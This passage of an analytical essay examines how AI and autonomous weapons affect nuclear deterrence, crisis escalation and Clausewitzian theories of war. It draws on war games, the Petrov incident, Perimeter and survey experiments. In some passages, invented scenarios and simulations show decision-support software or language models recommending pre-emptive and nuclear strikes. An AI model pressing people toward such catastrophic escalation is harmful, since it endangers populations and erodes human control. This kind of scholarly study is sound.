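The evidence on unintended escalation is more mixed. It happened in the RAND game, and accidents made Payne's games more dangerous. But the experts in the Taiwan game adjusted their response to China's behaviour, and the governments in the real crises stopped before the crises ran out of control. Two crises are a very small sample. Even if half of all such crises ran out of control, there would be a 25 percent chance that neither of these two would. The claim is also about opposing weapons that can return fire without an order, and neither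 crisis involved them.

RAND's finding that crewed forces deter better is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone provokes less retaliation, because an attacker who expects a mild response has less reason to hold back. If replacing crewed aircraft with drones tripled the number of shootdowns but halved the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk of war would still rise by about half.

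## Deterrence and nuclear forces

Deterrence means stopping an opponent from attacking by convincing its leaders that they would regret it. A state can threaten to defeat the attack, which strategists call denial, or to hurt the attacker afterwards, which they call punishment. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. The threat of punishment isn't credible if the enemy's first strike could destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Nuclear powers therefore depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked.

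### Why a force that survives removes the reason to preempt

Suppose country A has 200 nuclear warheads and country B could destroy 95 percent of them in a surprise attack. A's ten remaining warheads could still destroy ten cities, whereas an army that lost 95 percent of its tanks would be defeated. B therefore has little to gain by attacking. A's leaders can also take time to check an alarming radar reading, because they could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. B knows this, so it worries less that A will fire in a panic.

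Horowitz calls such a relationship strategically stable. Neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war should begin only if someone deliberately chooses it. In an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and deterrence, a guest said that fear of retaliation has also made it hard for states to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons survive, someone with the authority to order their use survives, and the order reaches the forces. An attacker could therefore try to destroy the weapons, kill the leaders or cut communications between the leaders and the forces, and AI might help with all three.

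### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear powers protect their weapons largely by hiding them. Russia and China have missiles on trucks that can disperse along roads and into forests, and several countries keep missiles on submarines. A strike against such forces is called a counterforce strike, and the hardest part has always been finding them.

On land, AI could combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow trucks almost in real time. At sea, an attacker could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Software could then help predict where a submarine would go next. Horowitz cites an American naval research project, Task Force Ocean, which sought to train software to track objects at sea better than people can.

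An attacker that finds a launcher still has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. If the launcher is on a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile takes ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and hills would narrow the search further, and an attacker might update the missile's course in flight. But Horowitz thinks that combining real-time tracking and striking places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies. The attacker would have to track and hit every launcher in a large country at once, while the defender was trying to hide them.

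Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection and run for long periods on small batteries. They would also struggle to report what they found, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrow passages, would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz concludes that better algorithms would not be enough without advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

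AI might speed up those advances too. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, the science would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, detection technology would be 50 years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its service life. This is a thought experiment, and faster research could also make submarines quieter. But the example shows how much Horowitz's reassurance depends on the pace of progress. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed.

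According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would also have to succeed at several tasks at once, including destroying all of an enemy's submarines within minutes and stopping the enemy from launching as soon as it detects the attack. Missile defences could make up for a few failures, but there are too few interceptors today. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has only 44, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If one surviving submarine launched 100 warheads, the interceptors would stop about 24 of them. Pimpale argues that AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to deploy thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which would be a much larger change than better tracking alone.

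Pimpale also points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. An attacker would need to track them on the move only after their owner became alarmed and dispersed them. An attacker that doubted it could track them would therefore do best to strike before they left. In a crisis, the defender could make the launchers safer by dispersing them, but this may look like preparation for an attack.

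### Attacks without nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, strategists generally assumed that only nuclear weapons could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on new weapons and stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe what could change if drones, precise missiles or cyberattacks could destroy those forces instead. An attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the victim had lost much of its nuclear arsenal.

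Ukraine's drone raid of June 2025 was a small attack on nuclear forces, since the Russian bombers it hit can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so it is weak evidence of how a government would respond if it thought it was losing its ability to retaliate.

Most radars and command posts don't move, which makes them easier targets than missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include small AI-steered drones among the technologies that could undermine mutual assured destruction. The danger is greatest where a country uses the same radars, satellites or communication links for its nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might destroy a radar to protect its aircraft in a conventional battle, and the radar's owner might conclude that the strike was preparation for a nuclear attack.

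A country that feared losing a conventional war very quickly might adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors indicated an attack, before any warhead had landed. Or it could authorize local commanders in advance to launch if they lost contact with the capital. Both policies protect the country's ability to retaliate, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely.

Horowitz doubts that fast defeats would change as much as this suggests. Nuclear powers have always planned for conventional wars that go badly, usually under time pressure, and a country that loses its army in a week may still have all its submarines. This argument is convincing for countries whose submarines are safe at sea, but less so for a country whose nuclear missiles are close to the front.

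### Petrov and automated early warning

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly have started with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

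Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the early-warning system. That may overstate one man's role, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have had doubts. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with an officer telling them the attack was real.

Oko did not use machine learning, and software that did could fail in new ways. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to learn from. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could try to deceive it. If a government trusted the software, it might employ fewer watch officers, or automation bias might make the officers less willing to overrule it. Petrov doubted Oko's warning because it did not fit his idea of how Americans would start a war, and that idea did not come from Oko.

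A sceptical officer also needs other information to check the warning against. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, interviewed 32 experts about this problem. Its report describes a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. If the same software filtered the satellite data, the radar data and the intelligence reports, an officer in Petrov's position might see three sources agree when all three contained the same mistake.

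The main objection is that militaries have little reason to automate early warning so completely. The difficulty of proving that AI is reliable is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military, and errors have far worse consequences in nuclear forces than anywhere else. Leaders also want to keep their choices open in a crisis. Used more modestly, AI could make early warning safer. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and software that recognised sunlight on clouds might prevent a false alarm.

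### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Officials had to activate it first. As Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), it then monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, using sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, the leaders were presumed dead, and it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. By most accounts, it could also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active.

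The official in the bunker still had to decide whether Perimeter would launch, although people often cite the system as an example of machines taking over nuclear war. Perimeter was also meant to be stabilising, because Soviet leaders who were sure that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch at the first alarm. Oko's false alarm would not have triggered Perimeter, because no warhead had exploded and the leadership was still in contact. A system that waits for an explosion is much less vulnerable to false alarms than one that acts on a warning.

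Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive. They note that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for a US version. The argument for one is that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. But if the main danger is that an attack would kill the president, a country can also preserve its ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to successors in several places, without relying on sensors to trigger the transfer.

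### Which states doubt their second strike

Horowitz's central conclusion is that the more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Using AI to retaliate faster would gain a confident country little and add new risks of accidents, but a country that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first hour of a war may accept those risks.

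Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted by uncrewed nuclear weapons. Both could face opponents with stronger conventional forces, and North Korea's nuclear arsenal is small. Russia is a less obvious case, since it has one of the world's two largest arsenals. But it considers its conventional forces inferior to America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, which could explain its interest in uncrewed ones. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment. The United States, by contrast, chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 nuclear bomber.

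Uncrewed weapons could also make a weak nuclear power more secure. A drone that stays at sea for months is harder to destroy than a submarine that often returns to port, but it has no one on board to notice a mistake.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China is on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 nuclear warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. More warheads would normally worry its rivals, but they could also make China more confident that some would survive a first strike, and so less interested in risky automation. Limiting the growth of an arsenal might therefore make it harder to limit its automation.

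The Soviet Union complicates Horowitz's conclusion. It had thousands of warheads and still developed Perimeter, because it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could give an order. To be confident in its second strike, a state must therefore also be confident that its chain of command would survive an attack. Few large powers seem fully satisfied with their position today. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

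The type of government could also affect whether a state automates its nuclear forces. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to launch or turn their weapons on the regime. Software would let these rulers rely on fewer people. But they also dislike giving up control, so it is hard to say which motive would be stronger. Horowitz presents all of this as a prediction that could prove wrong, since armies have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear forces.

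If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at hunting submarines may make itself less safe. A rival that merely suspects its submarines are vulnerable has a reason to automate its warning systems or to launch sooner.

### Threats with no lives at stake

Most deterrence does not involve nuclear threats. The United States, for example, stations troops in South Korea who could not stop a full invasion by themselves. Schelling explained what such troops could do instead: "bluntly, they can die". North Korea knows that their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

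*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) considers what would happen if Congress replaced the American soldiers in South Korea with robotic sentries. The robots might fight just as well, but nobody would mourn them, so South Korea might doubt that America would come to its aid. It could respond by expanding its own forces or even building nuclear weapons. This problem concerns deterrence by punishment more than deterrence by denial, because an attacker would have to take robots that could defeat an invasion seriously whether or not anyone mourned them.

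The United States could try to restore the threat by programming its weapons to strike North Korea automatically if enough troops crossed the border. South Korea would believe this only if Washington could not call off the attack at the last moment, so the weapons would have to cut their communications once they decided to strike. A computer error or a large military exercise could then start an unintended war.

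Leys expects clashes between drones on patrol to be "more likely but less dangerous" than clashes between pilots. There was a public outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, but the public hardly reacted when China seized an American underwater drone that December. This fits the war games in which players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone. Leaders who expect a mild reaction may also send out more patrols.

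Deterrence also depends on promises of restraint, because an opponent that expects an attack anyway has no reason to hold back or to stop fighting. A government may be unable to keep such a promise if its weapons keep working without communications, since they cannot receive an order to stop. In another of Leys's invented crises, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships and then loses contact with them because both sides have destroyed each other's satellites. The governments agree to a ceasefire two weeks later, but one of the submarines sinks a Chinese cruiser during the talks. American officials admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China walks out.

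### Nuclear stability and smaller wars

If nuclear weapons make a full-scale war unthinkable, governments may feel safer starting small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out this idea, the stability–instability paradox, in the 1960s, arguing that a more stable nuclear balance makes peace less stable at lower levels of violence. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

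*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) compares two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, both sides know where the nuclear threshold is and can fight below it with little danger. In the "brinkmanship" version, any clash between nuclear powers carries some risk of getting out of control, and governments use that risk to frighten each other into concessions. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

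The difference matters most if drones make small clashes more frequent. Suppose two nuclear powers have 20 such clashes over several decades. If the red-line version is right, the chance of nuclear war hardly changes. But if each clash has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent.

Johnson argues that AI supports the brinkmanship version, because it leaves less time for second thoughts and adds new ways to misread an opponent. Johnson's main example is an invented crisis near Taiwan in 2030. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Fake videos and cyberattacks add to the confusion. American decision-support software detects Chinese nuclear launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber. China's software classifies the American activity as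 preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree at 7:50. Five minutes later, the American software recommends a limited nuclear response, and a nuclear exchange follows.

People approve the main decisions in this story, and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The software narrows their choices by classifying each defensive step as a threat and proposing a response within minutes. The story is an illustration and cannot show how likely such a crisis is. Johnson acknowledges that fictional scenarios produce claims nobody can disprove, and that human commanders might have found more time to think. A government might also question software that recommended nuclear war after two boats collided.

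Better warning technology might not solve the problem either. Johnson cites Jervis's comparison to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Similarly, leaders who trusted AI to detect danger early might take more risks.

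Real cases offer some support for both versions. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the incursion. India fought back, Pakistan failed, and neither side used nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war in Ukraine may be another case. Russia invaded and Western countries sent Ukraine advanced weapons, but Russia and the West avoided a direct war. This looks like the red-line version. But Schwartz and Horowitz report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. If that estimate was even roughly right, luck was part of the reason the war did not escalate further.

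Nuclear threats also affected which weapons Ukraine used. According to Trinkunas and Lin, Washington became more cautious about what it supplied, and Ukraine put more effort into its own heavy drones and cruise missiles. Partly successful nuclear deterrence can thus encourage a country to develop new conventional weapons.

### Automating a nuclear threat

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. The threat may be more believable if the leader making it appears unable to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether giving a computer control of nuclear weapons would have the same effect.

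Researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO, the Western military alliance, uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. People keep control of the launch in one version, while in the other, AI will launch the attack automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

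The first two experiments used members of the public, each of whom read only one version. The second removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the difference. The third used members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order because there were so few of them.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
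|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12 percentage points | Higher | No clear change (about 39 percent in both versions) |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Higher | No clear change |

The results only partly support the idea that automation makes threats more credible. The public found the automated threat more credible, but the second experiment did not clearly show that people became more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in, although they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. In the first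 experiment, between 42 and 47 percent of people still supported using force despite the automated threat.

A real government would also struggle to prove that it had automated anything, because a leader could announce a system that did not exist or secretly keep the ability to switch off a real one. The experiment removed this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the automation. The Soviet Union did not advertise Perimeter during the Cold War, so Perimeter provides no evidence about whether such a system frightens an opponent into backing down.

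If automated threats work, they could help an aggressor keep what it has seized, which is a very different purpose from Perimeter's. The system in the experiment also has a more dangerous trigger, because it would act on a report of aircraft or missiles, while Perimeter required a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking an exercise or a flock of birds for a NATO attack, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch over a 60-day crisis would be about 6 percent.

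That risk would help make the threat frightening, and it might deter Russia from building the system. But a leader who expected to lose a war might accept the risk. NATO would then have a strong reason to disable the computer before it could fire, perhaps with a cyberattack, and the computer might mistake this attempt for the attack it was designed to respond to.

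## Whether traditional ideas of war become obsolete

Theories of deterrence and escalation assume that people decide to fight, try to read each other's intentions, and can decide to stop. The most ambitious of the five claims is that these theories will fail once software takes over such decisions. Scholars usually test that claim against Clausewitz's *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century.

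### Clausewitz on politics, chance and passion

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined war as violence meant to force an opponent to do one's will. His best-known claim is that war continues politics by other means. On this view, how much a government wants something, such as a province, should determine how hard it fights and when it stops.

Clausewitz began by imagining war without politics. If two opponents cared only about beating each other, each would have to outdo the other's efforts, and the violence would have no limit. Real war could follow this logic only if it broke out suddenly, with no connection to the countries' earlier relations, and was decided by a single blow or several at once. The result would also have to be final, so that nobody needed to consider the politics that would follow. He thought real wars met none of these conditions, because rivals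 already know something about each other, armies and allies cannot all fight at the same moment, and a defeated state often regards its defeat as temporary.

Clausewitz concluded that war combines passion, chance and reason, which scholars call his trinity. Passion belongs mainly to the people, chance to the commander and the army, and reason, in the form of political purpose, to the government. The strength of each varies from war to war, and he warned that a theory that ignored any of them would contradict reality.

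Friction and the fog of war help explain why chance matters so much in war, and software has to handle both. Friction is the build-up of small problems, such as a late order or a flooded road, that makes an army perform worse than its plan. The fog of war is the uncertainty in what commanders know.

### War's nature and its character

Military writers often say that war has a lasting nature and a changing character. According to War on the Rocks (2014), war is by nature violent, interactive and political, and anything that lacks one of these qualities is not war. Its character is how people fight, which changes with technology, law and culture. On this view, the machine gun changed only war's character, and AI will do the same.

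Clausewitz is a weak authority for the idea that war's character changes while its nature stays the same. A discussion on War Room, a US Army War College site, suggests that this distinction is probably more recent. *No Guarantees When It Comes to War*, from the Association of the United States Army, points out that Clausewitz called war more than a chameleon. A chameleon changes only its colour, but in war the relations between passion, chance and policy can change too. Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, accordingly treats war's nature as variable. *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War* (2019), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, takes a middle position, arguing that the balance between passion, chance and policy is shifting while war's nature stays the same.

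Part of this dispute is about definitions. If war is political by definition, no technology can produce an unpolitical war, only violence that doesn't count as war. The practical question is whether AI could weaken political control so much that governments could no longer rely on theories of war that assume it.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) discusses "On Hyperwar", an article published that year by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company. They expect machine vision, autonomous swarms and cyber weapons together to reduce human decision-making to a minimum. Military writers divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. According to NSI's summary of a talk the two men gave in 2021, the time needed for all four could fall almost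 to zero, and the character of war could then start to blend with its nature. If war's nature lies in its human part, machines that replace that part change war's nature as well as the way people fight.

Their argument is strongest for the seconds in which two weapons engage each other. It explains less about why a war starts or what would persuade either side to end it. It is also partly advocacy, since Allen urged American leaders to make speed through the four steps central to their strategy.

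*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes a similar idea among some Chinese officers and military scholars. In their view, combat could reach a "singularity" at which it becomes too fast for human minds. People would then keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual decisions, and machines would do most of the fighting. The program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, did much to inspire this thinking. The Chinese military held high-level seminars on the match, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

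The comparison with Go leaves out most of what Clausewitz thought made war difficult. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes who has won. Kania also cautions that Chinese military views were not unified and that some writers warned against treating AI as all-powerful. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that outsiders still cannot accurately measure how far China's forces have adopted AI. Some officers' predictions of a singularity are therefore not evidence of what Chinese weapons can do.

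### Strategy by minds unlike ours

Another argument for a break with traditional ideas of war depends less on speed. In *The Age of AI* (2021), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher worried about strategies that people cannot follow. Their example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and won with sacrifices that few human masters would have risked. A general advised by such a system might win without knowing why. An enemy would have even more trouble working out what the general wanted, and deterrence and negotiation both depend on understanding the other side's aims.

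Kenneth Payne, who later ran the simulated nuclear crises between language models, argued in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) that strategy is a product of human psychology. People evolved in small groups, where they had to guess what others were thinking and protect their reputations. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons changed what leaders could do, but humans still made the strategic decisions. A machine making those decisions would be a deeper change because it would not have a human mind.

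Payne's own experiment complicates this argument, because the language models in it reasoned much as human strategists might. Systems like AlphaZero, which learn by playing against themselves, may form strategies in ways much stranger to humans. If a military combined the two, the language model could generate a clear, familiar-sounding explanation for a plan that the self-taught system had found.

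Jim Mattis, as US secretary of defense, was the most prominent person to express doubt that war's nature is fixed. He had long told officers to study history, and Small Wars Journal quotes him as saying that people had been fighting on this planet for 5,000 years. On 17 February 2018 (the date given in C4ISRNET's *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war*, 2018), a reporter on his plane asked whether AI would make war less human. The Department of Defense transcript, *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*, records that he was now questioning his belief that war's nature never changes, but did not yet have an answer.

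Mattis gave reasons for both views. He said ordinary drones are not really unmanned, because people fly them, load them and study their pictures. He considered AI weapons different, though someone would still have to "open the garage door and let them out". He thought war would no longer serve a political purpose if it ever ran completely automatically and everyone was a spectator.

### Why cheaper prediction could make people more important

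Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, and the economist Avi Goldfarb expect AI to increase the need for human judgment. Their 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguishes prediction from judgment. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank, while judgment is deciding how much each possible outcome matters. A weather program can predict rain, but whether someone should carry an umbrella also depends on how much they mind getting wet.

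Suppose software estimates an 80 percent chance that a truck is carrying a missile. A commander who values destroying the missile at 10 and counts killing an innocent driver as a loss of 30 should attack if the chance is above 75 percent. If the commander counts the driver's death as a loss of 90, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and the same estimate no longer justifies an attack. Better software can make the estimate more accurate, but it cannot determine how much the driver's death should count.

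Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machines can take over where both are available, but in war both are often missing.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals people can define in advance** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
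| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions. Companies have shared standards and courts, and their AI can learn from millions of similar transactions. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. Machine learning also works best when the patterns it has learned change slowly, so if AI speeds up war, it makes war harder for AI to predict.

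Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an intelligent enemy to adapt. If software becomes good at finding tanks, the enemy will hide them, feed the software false data, or attack the public's trust and the bonds between allies. Conflicts would then drag on without a clear result, which is almost the opposite of hyperwar. Both forecasts could be partly right, because individual fights can become faster while the war becomes longer. The war in Ukraine fits this combination better than either forecast alone.

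The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a related case about Ukraine in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, arguing that the war looked more like the world wars than a revolution in warfare. Tank losses were heavy but had precedents, and attacks still tended to succeed against thin defences and fail against deep, well-prepared ones. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, cites Biddle's earlier finding that deadlier weapons lead armies to spread out and adopt more complex tactics. Biddle's 2023 article predates the large-scale use of partly autonomous drones by both armies in Ukraine, so the patterns may have weakened. His argument is also about how armies win ground, so it is of little help in judging how two automated systems might start shooting.

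The distinction between prediction and judgment has also become less sharp since Goldfarb and Lindsay drew it. Payne's models weighed territory, reputation and nuclear war against one another without being told how much weight to give each. Machines can thus produce something that functions as judgment, if people allow it. Brenner, in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, expects people to be less willing to allow it for weightier decisions. That is plausible for a decision to invade, which leaders make over weeks, but less reassuring for a defensive system whose settings they approved months earlier.

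Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one human judgment can govern many actions when people can define in advance what to do in each situation. A navy might think it could do so on the open sea, where there are few civilians and warships are easy to recognise. Their case for human judgment is therefore weakest in settings like the strait where two drone swarms circle each other.

### A war that lasts an hour

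An extreme version of the crisis in that strait challenges the older ideas of war most. Suppose countries A and B face each other across 100 kilometres of water. Each has programmed its software to respond to an attack on its swarm by attacking the enemy's nearest ports and airfields.

At noon A's software mistakes sunlight for a rocket, as before. By 12:03 the swarms are gone and both systems have launched several hundred drones from land. The drones fly without radio links because both sides expect jamming, so nobody can recall them. They start arriving just after 12:30. By 12:50 each system has used up the drones its government gave it, and the attacks stop with about 300 people dead.

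No public evidence shows that any government has given software this much authority over attacks on another country's territory. But the case requires only slow drones and simple rules, and no AI more capable than today's.

This war comes close to meeting one of Clausewitz's three conditions for war without limits, since all the fighting consists of several nearly simultaneous blows. It doesn't meet the other two. A long quarrel came before it and explains why both governments chose such rules. The result also isn't final, because both countries still have armies, populations and allies that have taken no part.

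Lindsay revives an objection to such wars that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks. Nobody could do that in a war of 30 to 90 minutes, which would also be the system's first realistic test. AI could now write a repair much faster than a programmer could, but someone or something would first have to notice the fault and work out its cause during the attack. Parnas's argument is a good reason to doubt that such a system would win a war, and a poorly tested system is also more likely to start one.

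### Warning time

Governments want two kinds of warning. Strategic warning, over days or months, shows that a rival may be planning an attack. Tactical warning, over minutes or hours, shows that an attack has begun.

Strategic warning fails in an unusual way in the hour-long war, because there was no plan to attack. Spies in A's capital could have read every document without finding one. They needed to find the rule in A's software and the software's tendency to misread sunlight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts without ending strategic surprise, because the necessary data is often missing, corrupted or deliberately false. Forecasts of leaders' intentions would be even less useful if the leaders did not intend the attack.

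Tactical warning is useful partly because it gives people time to discover mistakes. Trinkunas and Lin recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the edge of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The first swarm in the strait left people no time to discover a mistake like this.

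The land-based drones, by contrast, took half an hour to arrive. Neither government could recall them, but both could use the time to clear the docks, move aircraft and get people into shelters. Warning time therefore no longer lets leaders prevent the exchange, but it can still mean 30 deaths instead of 300.

### Kahn's escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Thresholds separate groups of rungs, and one of the most important is the first use of nuclear weapons. A government can climb one rung to show resolve, watch how its rival responds, and then stop.

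The ladder assumes that both sides have time to think between rungs. If two automated systems took turns climbing, at one rung every ten seconds, they would go from the first rung to the last in just over seven minutes. Real systems could not climb that fast, because most weapons take time to reach their targets and software may have no access to the weapons needed for the higher rungs. But the hour-long war escalates from a clash between machines at sea to attacks on both countries' territory in three minutes. Leaders hear about both steps at about the same time, so neither can work as a signal.

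The highest rung of Kahn's escalation ladder is a war in which leaders fire everything they have without calculation, and political control ends there. Autonomous weapons could create another such point near the bottom of the ladder.

The escalation ladder fails as a guide to what happens within a single hour of automated fighting. It is still useful for designing AI weapons, because governments can write a threshold into the software, such as a rule never to attack the mainland. The software would then stop at that threshold, however fast it escalated up to that point. But the other side couldn't see the rule, so the rule wouldn't reassure them.

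### The pause for negotiation

Clausewitz thought it puzzling that armies at war ever stop fighting, because if waiting helps one side, the other should attack at once. He gave two main explanations for the pauses. The first is that defence is stronger than attack, so a side that would benefit from acting now may still be too weak to do so. The second is that commanders know little about the enemy and tend to overestimate its strength, which makes them cautious. Pauses give armies time to correct their mistakes. Without them, Clausewitz argued, each action would follow more closely from the last, passions would rise and war would move towards its extreme.

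AI could weaken both causes of delay. Better surveillance would give commanders more information, and cheap swarms could strengthen the attacker. In Ukraine, however, drones seem to have strengthened the defender on land, and the front moves slowly. AI is therefore more likely to reduce pauses in exchanges of missiles and drones than in campaigns to take territory.

The hour-long war leaves no time to negotiate. A and B might need half an hour to agree on what had happened, and by then the drones would be arriving. But the machines stop when they run out of drones, and diplomats can then negotiate. India and Pakistan ended four days of fighting in 2025 through phone calls between senior officers, and A and B could do the same at one o'clock. The idea of negotiating an end to a war therefore holds only after the exchange, and only if both systems have stopped. If one side had kept a second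 wave of drones in reserve with the same instructions, a stray shot could launch it during the talks.

### Casualties as a brake on leaders

Leaders who expect many deaths on their own side have a reason to avoid war. Automation weakens that reason, although Lindsay notes that AI can also increase the losses from war by making it more destructive.

Lindsay also argues that when a government sends machines to fight, its enemy cannot tell whether it does so because they fight best or because it cannot bear to lose soldiers. One way to find out is to kill people the government does care about, usually civilians. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan which found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the militants may have wanted revenge or easier targets.

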